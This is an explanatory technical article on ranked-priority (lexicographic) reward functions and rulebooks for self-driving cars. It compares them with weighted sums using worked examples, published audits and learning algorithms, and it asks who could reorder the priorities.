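# Ranked-priority reward functions for self-driving cars, and whether users should be allowed to reorder them

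## What is a ranked reward, and how does it differ from adding up scores?

A self-driving car has to choose a speed and a steering angle many times a second. Engineers can write rules for those choices by hand, or they can let a program learn them by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the program drives, usually in a simulator, receives a score for what happens, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scores higher. The rule that produces the scores is the reward function. Training produces a policy, the system's way of choosing an action in each situation. Because the reward function defines what the car learns to achieve, good engineering later on cannot make up for a bad one. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* that even a perfect learning algorithm is only as good as the measure it optimises.

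Driving has several goals that can conflict. A car could avoid crashes by never moving, but it would never arrive, and a car that is never late will sometimes speed or brake hard. Most designers combine the goals with a weighted sum. They multiply each goal's score by a weight and add the results, so enough of one goal can outweigh another. A ranking instead puts the goals in order of importance, and a lower goal counts only between options that tie on every higher goal. This is also called a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives the rule for comparing two lists of numbers, which is to find the first entry where they differ, compare the lists on that entry, and ignore the rest. A ranked reward function therefore keeps a separate score for each goal, along with the order in which to compare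 them.

### Three ways past an obstacle

Suppose something blocks the car's lane on a road with a double line that traffic may not cross. The car can clip the obstacle and carry on, swing over the line, or wait. Each option has three costs, and lower is better. (The 5 kJ in the table is about the energy of a 1,500 kg car moving at 9 km/h, so this is a bump.)

| Option | Collision energy (kJ) | Time over the line (s) | Delay (s) |
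|---|---|---|---|
| A: clip the obstacle | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B: cross the line | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| C: wait | 0 | 0 | 60 |

If the order is collision, line, delay, comparing collision energy eliminates A and leaves B and C tied at zero. Comparing time over the line then eliminates B, so the car waits, and it would still wait if the delay were an hour. If the order is collision, delay, line, the car crosses the line, because B has less delay than C. If delay comes first, the car chooses A, the only option with no delay. Three of the six possible orders end with the car hitting the obstacle.

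The designer could instead add the measures together, with weights of 100 for each kilojoule, 10 for each second over the line and 1 for each second of delay. A then scores 500, B scores 23 and C scores 60. The lowest total wins, so the car crosses the line, even though the weights follow the same order of importance as the ranking, which made it wait. For C to win, the line weight must exceed 28.5, so that B's two seconds over the line and three seconds of delay add up to more than 60.

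Leaving out the weights does not avoid the problem, because the units then act as weights. Without weights, A and B tie at 5, which treats one kilojoule of impact as equal to one second of delay. If we measure impact in joules instead, A's total becomes 5,000. A ranking avoids this particular problem because it compares the options on one measure at a time, and the option with less impact is the same in joules and kilojoules.

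### How far weights can imitate a ranking

A line weight of 30 reproduces the first ranking in this scene, with totals of 500, 63 and 60. But if the obstacle is a broken-down lorry and the wait is ten minutes, C's total rises to 600 and the car crosses the line again. Raising the line weight to 300 brings B's total to 603, above C's 600, but A's total is still only 500, so the car drives into the lorry. The designer must also raise the collision weight past 120, and a longer wait or a lighter bump would require raising it further.

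This repair eventually works if the designer can put limits on every scene the car will meet. If no wait exceeds 600 seconds and the smallest difference in line-crossing time that matters is 0.1 seconds, any line weight above 6,000 is enough. If a crossing can also last up to ten seconds and the smallest impact that matters is 0.1 kJ, the collision weight has to exceed about 606,000. Weights can therefore copy a ranking within known limits, though the ratios between them must be very large. No fixed weights can copy it in every scene without such limits.

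*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general version of this for reward functions that give a single number for the current state and action. If a policy always takes the same action in the same state, some reward of this kind will make it come out best, much as a line weight of 30 achieved C. It is harder for a reward to put all policies, including the mediocre ones, in the same order as the ranking does. The paper shows that if any single-number reward can reproduce a way of combining goals, then a weighted sum can, and that neither can reproduce a ranking except in degenerate cases, such as when all the goals are equivalent or exact opposites. The limits above no longer help because policies can act at random. Two policies may differ by an arbitrarily small chance of crossing the line, so there is no smallest difference from which to calculate a weight.

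Skalse and Abate argue that how a reward orders mediocre policies matters because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. The car ends up with an imperfect policy, and the reward's ordering determines which one.

### Orders with gaps, and who might fill them

A partial ranking, or preorder, may leave some goals unranked against each other or place them at the same rank. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (a different paper with the same main title), work out what this means for choosing an action. One action dominates another if it is better on some goal that ranks above every goal on which it is worse. Two actions are incomparable if each is better on a different goal and the order does not rank those two goals against each other. In the obstacle scene, if collision ranks first and line and delay are unranked against each other, B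 and C both dominate A. The order does not decide between B and C, so something else has to.

That gap is one place where someone other than the designer could make a choice. The candidates are the user (the passenger, driver or private owner), the operator (the company that runs a fleet of automated vehicles), the manufacturer and the regulator. Knox and colleagues' longer list of people with an interest in the reward includes pedestrians, cyclists and nearby residents, who bear some of the consequences but have no access to the settings. How a party changes the order matters as much as who the party is. If a user ranks delay above line where the order had left them unranked, she refines the order and keeps every existing priority. If the manufacturer had already ranked line above delay and she reverses them, she is reordering.

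### What published driving rewards implied

The worry about weighted sums matters in practice only if designers choose their weights badly, so Knox and colleagues checked whether they do. They gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they had found at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and examined ten closely, usually corresponding with the researchers who wrote them. They also devised eight sanity checks for a reward function. Failing any of the first five means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last three is a warning. Most of the checks need no training run, because one can calculate a given trip's total reward by hand.

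The simplest check of this kind compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone would rather the car stayed parked. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the calculation, and seven of those nine gave the higher total to the trip that ended in a crash.

The reward in the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, is an example. It gives 1 point per metre of progress, and subtracts 2 points for leaving the lane completely and 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, the crash earns 501 points and the parked car earns 0. A bigger penalty would correct that, but how big depends on the route. The total penalty for the crash has to exceed 503 points on a one-kilometre route and about 5,000 on a ten-kilometre one. As with the lorry, a weight that works for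 one trip is too small for a longer one.

For the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues asked how much risk each would accept. They looked for the indifference point, the probability p of a successful trip at which the reward makes no difference between staying parked and taking the gamble:

reward for staying parked = p × reward for success + (1 − p) × reward for a crash

One of the two rewards came from work on crossing intersections with a blocked view. Staying parked earns −1, a successful crossing 0.8 and a crash −10.1, which gives p = 0.83. Driving therefore scores higher on average than staying parked as long as the car completes slightly more than five crossings for each crash. The other reward, for driving among pedestrians, gives p = 0.96, or about 25 successes per crash. The trips were only 20 and 40 metres long, so these figures correspond to one collision every 0.11 km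 and every 1.02 km, respectively.

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with rough estimates for human drivers in the United States. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old, and even under the strictest, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that teenager would have been acceptable. The comparison is crude because the human figures are based on police-reported collisions multiplied by an estimated effect of alcohol, one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, and the calculations ignore the discounting of future reward that nearly all the papers used in training. The rewards also came from research, so they are weak evidence of what any company uses on the road. Still, a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error, and the seven failures on the parked-car check do not depend on the human figures.

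Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues that they had designed their rewards by trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained with it, watched the result, adjusted the sum, and repeated the process. A designer who works this way tunes the reward until one algorithm behaves acceptably in one set of test scenes, and nobody knows what the same weights will do with another algorithm or in other scenes.

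One argument for lenient collision penalties is that a car crashes constantly early in training, and if the penalty for crashing is too large, it may learn that the best policy is to sit still. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens but reply that the true reward should not depend on the learner's current skill. They suggest starting from a competent policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper value during training.

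The published sums accept far too many crashes, but that doesn't show that a ranking would do better. A strict ranking with collisions on top has no indifference point, because it favours staying parked at every p below 1 and driving only at p = 1. Since every real trip carries some risk, a car that followed it would never leave its parking space. Shakerinava and colleagues trace the missing indifference point to the continuity axiom of utility theory, which says that some mixture of a better and a worse outcome is always exactly as good as a middling one. Knox and colleagues' test relies on that axiom, and a strict ranking violates it. Any usable ranking has to be less strict, typically by including a tolerance, a difference on the higher goal small enough to treat as a tie. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a tolerance in its definition, which keeps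 every policy within a set margin of the best on the first goal, then chooses among those on the second, and so on.

### After the audit: better weights or an explicit order

Knox and colleagues did not recommend a ranking. They tentatively proposed pricing every outcome in money, so that the terms could be added without arbitrary weights, and noted that the US Department of Transportation already put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) were more critical of adding terms in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. They sorted the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and examined how the papers combined them. Most papers added the terms, which gives safety no priority over progress. Others weighted them by hand, with little to guide the choice and no reason to expect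 one set of weights to suit both a motorway merge and a city street. The review's one example of a ranking put correct lane changes first, then safety, traffic rules and comfort. It needed a hand-set threshold for each goal and could not give two goals equal importance.

The review recommends using a rulebook, a set of rules with a full or partial ranking. It also finds that Knox and colleagues' checks are hard to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving, and calls for an automatic version. Later papers by the same group cite the review as confirming the 2023 findings. It does confirm the findings on how designers combine goals, and adds many more examples. But it did not repeat the calculations that compare crashed cars with parked ones, so the counts of seven and nine are still based only on the original sample.

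Replacing weights with a ranking has proved difficult in practice. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) arranged their goals in a rulebook-like hierarchy, then converted the levels back into weights of 1, 1/4 and 1/16 because the learning algorithm needed a single number. Driving risk and progress share a level, so a gain in one can still offset a loss in the other. They kept progress high because a car with too little reward for moving may learn to stand still. In their 2026 paper, the group counts this reward among those that lose the hierarchy by collapsing it into one number. Their newer method keeps a separate estimate for each goal until the car chooses an action.

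There is now a better way to choose the weights in a sum. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) replaces trial and error with a procedure that invents pairs of trips, asks a person which is better, and uses each answer to rule out a large share of the remaining possible weights. This should produce far more defensible weights than the ones in the 2023 audit, provided the person is willing to trade one goal against another. Someone who puts avoiding collisions strictly first would reject every extra collision, however much time it saved, so her answers would push the weight on time towards zero. At zero, the sum gives a quick safe trip and a slow safe one the same score, even though her ranking would put the quick one first.

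Weighted sums are still commonly used. *SafeAlign-VLA* (2026) trains a driving model on a weighted sum of trajectory quality, risk avoidance and progress to the goal. *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026), a study of merging traffic, also uses the weight on keeping one's desired speed as a measure of how aggressive a driver is, and notes that a larger weight means less emphasis on safe distance.

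That remark matters for deciding who may adjust the car. Suppose a hurried passenger could change only the delay weight in the obstacle example, where the weights are 100, 10 and 1. The car would cross the line at delay weights up to 160 and hit the obstacle above that, even though nobody had changed the collision weight. Under a ranking with collision on top, she could swap line and delay, and this would determine whether the car waited or crossed the line, but it would not choose the collision.

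## How is each priority made measurable, and what order do designers choose?

A car cannot follow "collisions first, then traffic rules" until someone turns each priority into a number a computer can calculate. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) sets out a way to do this for the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company then owned by the parts maker Aptiv. Each rule in the rulebook has a violation score and a place in the ranking.

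### Rules as scores

A rule in a rulebook is a function that assigns a number to a whole outcome, which is everything that happens from start to finish, including the movements of other road users. Zero means full compliance, and a higher number means a worse violation. No outcome is excluded in advance, because sometimes every available outcome is terrible, such as when a collision is unavoidable, and the car still has to choose the least bad one.

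A speed limit of 45 km/h, for example, can be scored in several ways. The simplest version scores 0 if the car never exceeds the limit and 1 if it does. Once the car has exceeded the limit, even for a good reason, this version gives it no incentive to slow down again, because the score is already 1. A second version counts the seconds above the limit, which restores the incentive but treats 50 km/h and 90 km/h alike. A third multiplies those seconds by the highest excess speed. Ten seconds at 50 km/h score 10 on the second version and 50 on the third, while four seconds at 90 km/h score 4 and 180, so the slower drive is worse on the second version and the faster drive is worse on the third.

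A yes/no rule causes bigger problems at the top of the ranking. Suppose a pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop. Hitting her at 50 km/h and at 30 km/h both score 1 on the collision rule, so lower rules decide between them. If only the comfort rule separates them, the car won't brake hard. Censi and colleagues propose scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies instead. Energy rises with the square of speed, so the slower impact transfers about 36% as much, and the collision rule now favors braking.

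### From ranked rules to ranked outcomes

The ranking of rules then produces an order on outcomes. Write r(x) for the violation score of outcome x on rule r. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y under this condition:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ ranked above r with r′(x) < r′(y)

For every rule that x breaks more badly than y, y breaks some more important rule more badly than x. If the rules are ranked in a single line from most to least important, this condition gives the lexicographic order.

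Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that comes up behind a stationary vehicle and has four possible paths. The first leaves the car stuck behind the vehicle. The second squeezes past without leaving the lane. The third and fourth cross the lane boundary and leave plenty of room, and the fourth is the longest. The rule against getting stuck ranks highest and the rule for short paths lowest. Lane keeping and clearance (the distance from obstacles) rank between them but are not ranked against each other.

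All three paths that get past are better than getting stuck, and the third is better than the fourth because it is shorter. The second can't be ranked against either, because it is better on lane keeping but worse on clearance. The planner took the car over the boundary when the researchers ranked clearance above lane keeping, and kept it in its lane when they reversed the order.

nuTonomy's working rulebook had about 15 rules for a limited area of operation. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, in about a dozen priority groups. They regarded only human safety at the top as fixed, with every other priority between groups open for discussion. They also thought that engineers should not settle the priorities that concern safety and liability, which belong in national or global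 regulation after a public debate. Manufacturers could then fill in the rest.

### Nineteen rules and their scores

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) presents a much fuller set of rules as part of a benchmark for testing driving systems in simulation. It collects 19 objectives from earlier work and gives each a formula. In the table, "vulnerable road users" are people such as pedestrians and cyclists.

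| Rules | What the formula measures |
|---|---|
| 1–2. No collision with vulnerable road users; none with vehicles | Kinetic energy the car loses, plus what the person gains or the other vehicle loses |
| 3. Stay within the drivable area | Area of the car outside it, plus squared distance from it, at the worst moment |
| 4. Stay on the correct side of the road | Area of the car on the wrong side, summed over time |
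| 5, 7. Time to collision with vulnerable road users; with vehicles | Predicted time until a collision, which should stay above a minimum |
| 6. Acknowledge vulnerable road users | Whether the car slows enough when it is heading too close to someone too fast |
| 8–9. Clearance from vulnerable road users off the road; on the road | Largest shortfall below a minimum distance |
| 10–12. Clearance from vehicles in front; on the left; on the right | Largest shortfall below a minimum distance |
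| 13. Speed limit | Square of the highest excess speed |
| 14. Lane keeping | Number of time steps when the car is not fully inside its lane |
| 15. Lane centring | Distance from the centreline, summed over time |
| 16. Progress | How near the car gets to its target area |
| 17–19. Comfort | Jerk (the rate of change of acceleration), forward acceleration and sideways acceleration, each summed over time |

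Rule 3 shows how much thought a simple requirement can need. Its score is

the maximum over time of (area of the car outside the drivable area + distance²)

where the distance is the gap between the car and the nearest drivable ground. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers 8.1 m². With half of it off the road, the score is 4.05, and with all of it just off the road, the score is 8.1. If the formula measured only the area, the score would stay at 8.1 however far the car went into a field. The squared distance keeps it rising, so a car three metres beyond the edge scores 17.1.

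The two time-to-collision rules look alike but use different assumptions. For another vehicle, the formula assumes that both vehicles keep their current velocities. For a pedestrian or cyclist, it assumes that the car keeps its velocity while the other person suddenly stops, which is more cautious when that person is about to clear the car's path.

The speed rule squares the car's highest speed above the limit. Squaring doesn't change the ranking when the outcomes are certain, but measuring the highest speed instead of the duration does. A car that is 5 km/h over the limit for one second scores the same as one that is 5 km/h over for an hour.

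Unlike most of the other rules, lane centring has no threshold below which the car complies. Two trips will almost never have the same total distance from the centreline, so under a strict ranking, any lower-ranked rule would rarely affect which trip is chosen. Chang and colleagues note that a designer can add a threshold, so that small deviations count as compliance and trips with only small deviations tie.

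### Two orders compared

Nineteen rules can be partially ranked in more than 10³⁵ ways, and nobody could justify choosing one of these rankings pair by pair. Chang and colleagues therefore sort the rules into seven groups and rank the groups, which have only 5,040 strict orders. A higher group as a whole takes precedence over a lower one. Each group also has its own internal order, which might give more weight to rules that protect vulnerable road users.

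The table sets their baseline beside the order that Abouelazm and colleagues used in their 2026 study, which trained cars in the CARLA simulator.

| Place | Chang and colleagues | Abouelazm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety-critical rules, which directly affect the safety of road users | Safety: no collisions, no leaving the road |
| 2 | Road compliance: keeping to the structure of the road | Risk: keeping clearance and making collisions less likely |
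| 3 | Safety-enhancing rules, which make traffic safer and smoother though a breach may not be an immediate danger | Lane keeping |
| 4 | Social interpretability: being predictable to others | Progress |
| 5 | Precautionary measures against foreseeable risks | Comfort |
| Lowest | Progress and passenger comfort | |

Both orders put collisions at the top and progress and comfort at the bottom. Abouelazm and colleagues rank comfort last because it mainly affects ride quality. The orders differ in the middle, on nearly the same pair of rules that Censi and colleagues left unranked in their example.

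When a car passes a pedestrian on a narrow two-way road with no oncoming traffic, the order of priorities affects how much room it gives her. Chang and colleagues classify driving on the wrong side as a breach of road compliance and clearance as safety-enhancing. Their baseline ranks road compliance higher, so the car stays on its own side and passes close to her. Under the other order, clearance comes before lane keeping, so the car crosses the centre line to give her room. If there were a second lane in the same direction, the car would probably behave the same way under both orders, because Chang and colleagues' baseline also favours changing lanes to gain clearance.

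Neither paper fully justifies its choice. Abouelazm and colleagues put risk directly below safety so that near misses count before any gain in progress, and they put lane keeping next because it supports safety and makes the car predictable. This explains why risk outranks progress, but not why it outranks lane keeping. They also trained a version that doesn't rank risk and lane keeping against each other. Chang and colleagues' group descriptions suggest a reason for the opposite order, since breaking a safety-enhancing rule may not put anyone in immediate danger, but that may also be true of crossing the centre line of an empty road.

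Chang and colleagues call their order a reference baseline and expect it to change with the situation. Progress might rank above road compliance for an ambulance on duty, and clearance and precaution should matter more for a car with weak brakes. They would rank predictability higher in dense traffic, such as at a busy intersection, because hesitation confuses other drivers. Abouelazm and colleagues tested their cars at intersections without signals, where drivers must negotiate with each other, but did not give predictability a separate place in their order.

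### How wording changes the result

Two designers can rank the rules in the same order and still build cars that drive differently, because they may measure violations of a rule differently. In the benchmark, the score for clearance from other vehicles is the largest shortfall during the trip. Chang and colleagues also tried adding up all the shortfalls. Suppose one route passes a single parked car 0.6 metres too close, and another passes five parked cars, each 0.2 metres too close. The largest shortfall is 0.6 metres on the first route and 0.2 on the second, so the second is better by that measure. The sums are 0.6 and 1.0 metres, so the first is better if the shortfalls are added up.

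To see how often wording matters, they applied three alternative versions to pairs of driving paths on which people had already stated a preference. Using the sum of the shortfalls instead of the largest one changed the rulebook's choice for only six pairs. Changing the rule about staying on the correct side of the road so that it checked only the car's centre point, rather than the whole car, changed the choice for 69 pairs.

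The third alternative used the direction the car is pointing, instead of the path it is about to take, to determine which vehicles count as "in front" or "to the left". It altered 23 choices, but in 251 cases it changed which rule decided the comparison. That could matter to a regulator or court asking why the car acted as it did, since a different rule may lead to the same action.

Thresholds raise a similar problem. Censi and colleagues suggest learning the minimum clearance from data, so that a car can adapt to local driving habits while the safety rules keep top priority. Whoever sets that clearance can change how closely the car passes obstacles without changing the order of priorities, so a policy that only controls reordering would not cover it.

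The wording is hard to settle even when the law supplies it. Motional operates self-driving cars in Nevada and uses rulebooks, and Kontrol makes software that checks cars' compliance with traffic law. Each company had a team translate the same two Nevada road rules, on yielding at intersections and using turn signals, into formulas. The teams worked independently but agreed on a template for stating each rule's purpose, when it applies, and what counts as a violation.

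The two teams used similar mathematics but read the law differently. Motional's team tried to capture the intention behind each rule as well as its text, which produced broader and more restrictive formulas. Kontrol's team kept as close to the text as possible and assumed that other laws covered whatever it left out. For example, the turn-signal law sets a minimum signalling distance but no maximum. Motional added a maximum from other sources to its formula, while Kontrol did not.

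The yielding rule leaves even more open to interpretation, because the law does not define yielding. Read strictly, it requires the car to stay out of the intersection until the other vehicle has cleared all of it. A more lenient reading only requires the car to stay out of the area where their paths overlap. A formula also needs a way to determine who yields when two vehicles arrive together, and it may need a prediction of where the other vehicle will go. Companies predict this with their own methods, so two cars with the same rule at the same rank could compute different answers about whether one of them had broken it.

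The turn-signal law looks more precise, since it requires a signal for at least the last 100 feet before a turn in a business or residential district and 300 feet elsewhere. But a car that has just joined a road may have to turn again before it has travelled that far, so it cannot comply. A yes/no rule would score every such turn as 1, a violation, whether or not the car signalled. A score based on the missing distance would still make the car signal for as long as it could.

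Motional and Kontrol did not publish a detailed comparison of their formulas, and they warned that a larger study might find a wider variety of interpretations. Two teams and two laws are too few to show how common such disagreements are. Still, the teams found these problems in a pair of laws that included one picked for its clear numbers, which suggests that the other laws a car must follow won't be much easier.

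### Inferring an order from people's choices

Designers can infer an order from people's preferences instead of choosing one themselves. They show people pairs of outcomes, ask which is better, and look for the ranking that best explains the answers. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) presents a method for this. Its examples come from medicine, but the method applies to any choice with several goals.

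The method models people as following a ranking with tolerances, but it also allows for inconsistent answers. For criterion i, the probability that someone regards option x as significantly better than option y is

P(x better on i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ × (rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ)))

Here rᵢ is the option's score on the criterion, with higher scores better, and εᵢ is the tolerance. The number αᵢ measures consistency: at zero the answers are random, and the larger it is, the more reliably they follow the scores. If x leads by exactly the tolerance, the probability is one half. A matching formula gives the probability that x is significantly worse, and the remaining probability is a tie. With two criteria, the full model is

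P(x chosen) = P(x better on 1) + P(tie on 1) × P(x better on 2)

and each further criterion adds a term that requires ties on all the criteria above it. The program searches for the scores, tolerances and order that make the observed choices most likely. Earlier methods for learning rankings needed a list of criteria to start from, while this one works out the criteria as well.

Hüyük and colleagues applied the method to about 2.45 million comparisons implied by liver transplant decisions in the United States in 2019, treating each patient who received an organ as preferred to the others who were waiting. They compared patients on two quantities: need, based on how long a patient would survive without a transplant, and benefit, the extra days of life the organ would provide. The resulting model ranked need first, with a tolerance equivalent to about 65 days. When the difference in need exceeded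 that tolerance, no difference in benefit could make the patient with less need the likelier choice. A weighted-sum model fitted to the same data instead counted each day of need as equal to about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference.

The ranking matches how the allocation system works. Organs are offered according to how sick patients are, and clinicians then accept or refuse an offer partly according to how much their patient would benefit. The method recovered this known order, which is a reason to trust it. But it can only describe what the choosers did, so it would have recovered an unfair order just as readily.

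A good fit also doesn't prove that people are using a ranking. Hüyük and colleagues say the method finds the ranking that fits best, without assuming that an exact one exists. In another test, they simulated an expert who compared cancer treatments by ranking a safe white blood cell count above a smaller tumour. After 1,000 comparisons, the method predicted 92.4% of new choices correctly, against 89.1% for a single-score model trained on the same comparisons. Even though a ranking had generated the choices, the gap is not much larger than the method's error margin of 2.7 percentage points. If the two models are that hard to tell apart in a simulation, people's answers about driving may not reveal whether they rank safety above speed or just give it a large weight.

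The model also uses the same number, αᵢ, to represent one person's inconsistent answers and disagreement among people who each answer consistently. If half of a group puts clearance first and half puts lane keeping first, the fitted order may not represent anyone's view, and it gives no reason to side with either half.

Few choices ever come down to a low-ranked criterion, so few answers will show whether people rank, say, smooth braking above smooth steering. Data on the top priorities can be missing too. If none of the options shown to people involves a collision, their answers can't show how they rank avoiding collisions.

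Chang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by limiting what the data can decide. Their program starts from the baseline order, tries swapping pairs of groups, keeps the swap that best improves agreement with people's choices, and repeats until no swap helps. When they fitted a separate order to each traffic scene, they fixed the safety-critical group at the top so that its priority came from the designers rather than from people's choices.

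In one scene, several pedestrians came close to the car. The baseline favoured swerving or changing lanes to restore clearance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course, so the program moved predictability above the safety-enhancing rules. Chang and colleagues suspect that people were reacting to who had caused the problem, since the pedestrians had approached the car. If so, the clearance rule needed to distinguish between gaps the car closes and gaps other people close, but the program could only change the order of the rules.

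## How does a car learn or plan so that lower priorities give way to higher ones?

Once designers have scored and ordered the priorities, the car needs a way to choose its actions. It can learn one by practising in a simulator, or it can plan by repeatedly working out a new path from the scores as it drives. The simplest learning method filters the possible actions one goal at a time.

### Filtering the actions

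Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, keeps a Q-value for each action in each situation. This is the estimated future reward from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. An ordinary Q-learning program has one Q-value per action and takes the action with the highest. A lexicographic version has a separate Q-value for each goal. It starts with every action and drops those that fall short of the best on the top goal by more than the tolerance. Then it does the same for the second goal, looking only at the actions that remain, and so on down the ranking. If A₀ is the set of all actions in situation s and τ is the tolerance, the filter is

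Aᵢ = every action a in Aᵢ₋₁ with Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ (highest Qᵢ in Aᵢ₋₁) − τ

If more than one action survives the last goal, the car picks among them at random.

Suppose a car reaches a junction where a parked van blocks the view, and safety ranks above progress.

| Action | Safety Q-value | Progress Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | −0.10 | 0 |
| Creep | −0.15 | 3 |
| Go | −2.0 | 8 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the safety cut-off is −0.10 − 0.1 = −0.20. Stop and creep pass, but go does not. Creep has the better progress value of the two, so the car creeps forward. With a tolerance of 0.01, the cut-off is −0.11 and only stop passes, so the car stays where it is regardless of the progress values.

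### Learning the Q-values

The filter also has to operate during training, because a Q-value depends on what the car will do next. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* gives this rule for updating goal i after the car takes action a in situation s and ends up in situation s′:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Qᵢ(s, a) + α × (Rᵢ + γᵢ × highest Qᵢ(s′, a′) among actions a′ in Aᵢ₋₁)

Here Rᵢ is the reward the car just received on that goal, α is the learning rate, and γᵢ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The formula is the same as in ordinary Q-learning, except that it takes the highest value over only the actions left after filtering by the higher-priority goals, rather than over all actions.

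For example, one step before the junction, the car might earn a progress reward of 1, with a current progress estimate of 4, a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9. With a tolerance of 0.1, the best progress value it can use for the junction is the value of 3 for creep, so the new estimate is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 3) = 3.85. Ordinary Q-learning would use the value of 8 for go and get 6.1, which includes progress that the safety filter will never allow.

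### From fixed thresholds to tolerances

Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári brought ranked goals into reinforcement learning in 1998. Li and Czarnecki (2018) adapted the idea to neural networks and city driving in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*. As they describe it, the 1998 method capped every Q-value at a fixed threshold, so all actions above the threshold counted as equally acceptable.

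Li and Czarnecki found that a fixed threshold works badly with a neural network, because the network's estimates are never exact. Suppose the safety threshold is −0.2 and the discount factor is 0.99. If the network underestimates the value of the next situation by more than about 0.002, the update marks a safe action as falling below the threshold. They therefore replaced the fixed threshold with a margin below the best available action, the kind of tolerance used in the junction example. The designer then only has to decide how much worse than the best action is acceptable, and doesn't need to know in advance what a good Q-value is.

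The car chose among nine actions, such as braking gently or moving one lane to the left, and had four levels of priority. First, a hand-written rule removed impossible lane changes. Next came learned filters for safety and then for traffic rules, followed by a hand-written preference for speed and comfort. Engineers can mix written and learned parts because each level passes only a list of the remaining actions to the next.

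After training at a simulated four-way intersection, the car with learned filters collided in 10.9% of 1,000 test episodes. A car trained on a weighted sum collided in 32.9%, and other weights that Li and Czarnecki tried did no better. The filter car's collision rate fell to 3.6% when its network also learned to estimate the danger from each nearby vehicle separately. The ranking was the same in both versions, so this improvement came from a better way of estimating risk. The researchers still had to adjust the safety tolerance by hand before the test.

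### When does the learning rule work?

The 2022 paper proves that lexicographic Q-learning converges to the policy the ranking calls for, if five conditions hold:

1. There are finitely many situations and actions.
2. The rewards have upper and lower limits.
3. Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy eventually reaches an end state.
4. For each action in each situation, the learning rates add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.
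5. The tolerance is above zero and smaller than the gap between any two actions' true Q-values, on any goal in any situation.

The fourth condition means that the car must try every action in every situation infinitely often, including actions that cause crashes. The method is meant to produce a policy that is safe when training ends, but it doesn't guarantee safety during training, so the training should be done in a simulator.

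The fifth condition is the hardest to meet, because nobody knows the gaps before training. In the junction example, the safety gap between stopping and creeping is 0.05, so the theorem covers the car with a tolerance of 0.01, which stops, but not the car with a tolerance of 0.1, which creeps. Read literally, the condition also rules out exact ties, which are the only cases where a strict ranking lets a lower goal count. The paper's appendix treats ties as ordinary, so the intended limit is presumably the smallest nonzero gap. The tolerance must also be positive because estimates fluctuate during training, and without any tolerance the filter would keep discarding one of two equally safe actions over a tiny error.

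For larger tolerances, the paper guarantees only that the eventual loss on each of the top two goals is at most τ/(1 − γ). It gives no such limit for the third goal and below. Both results assume a table with an entry for every situation and action. A car with cameras encounters far too many situations for such a table, so a neural network has to estimate the Q-values, and the proofs no longer apply.

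The paper's one driving test shows the risk of relying on the ranking alone. A car had to cross a busy intersection, and avoiding a penalty of 1 for each collision ranked above earning a reward of 10 for reaching its destination. Every method tested collided about as often as a car that chose its actions at random, although all of them learned to collect more reward. The paper calls this failing gracefully, since the methods still improved on the second goal when the first proved too difficult. That is a poor way for a car to fail, because the program pursues its destination when it hasn't learned to tell safe actions from dangerous ones.

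### Adjusting a policy without listing its actions

Filtering needs a list of actions, but steering angle and acceleration vary continuously. Policy-gradient methods don't need the list. They represent the policy as a neural network with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and compute the gradient, the direction of change in those parameters that raises the expected score fastest. Each goal has its own gradient, and the gradients may point in conflicting directions.

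*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* handles the conflict with Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for optimising one quantity while holding others within limits. Let Kᵢ be the policy's expected score on goal i, and let kⱼ be the level it has reached on a higher goal j. The method then tries to

maximise Kᵢ, subject to Kⱼ ≥ kⱼ − τ for every higher goal j

It does this by maximising a single expression with an adjustable multiplier λⱼ for each higher goal:

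Kᵢ + the sum over higher goals of λⱼ × (Kⱼ − kⱼ + τ)

If a higher goal drops below its limit, its multiplier grows, which pushes the policy back towards that goal. Suppose safety has reached −0.10 and the tolerance is 0.02, so the limit is −0.12. An update in favour of progress lowers safety to −0.32, which is 0.20 below the limit. If the multiplier's learning rate is 0.5, the multiplier rises by 0.10, and it keeps rising at each update until safety is back to −0.12. Once safety is above the limit, the multiplier shrinks, but never below zero.

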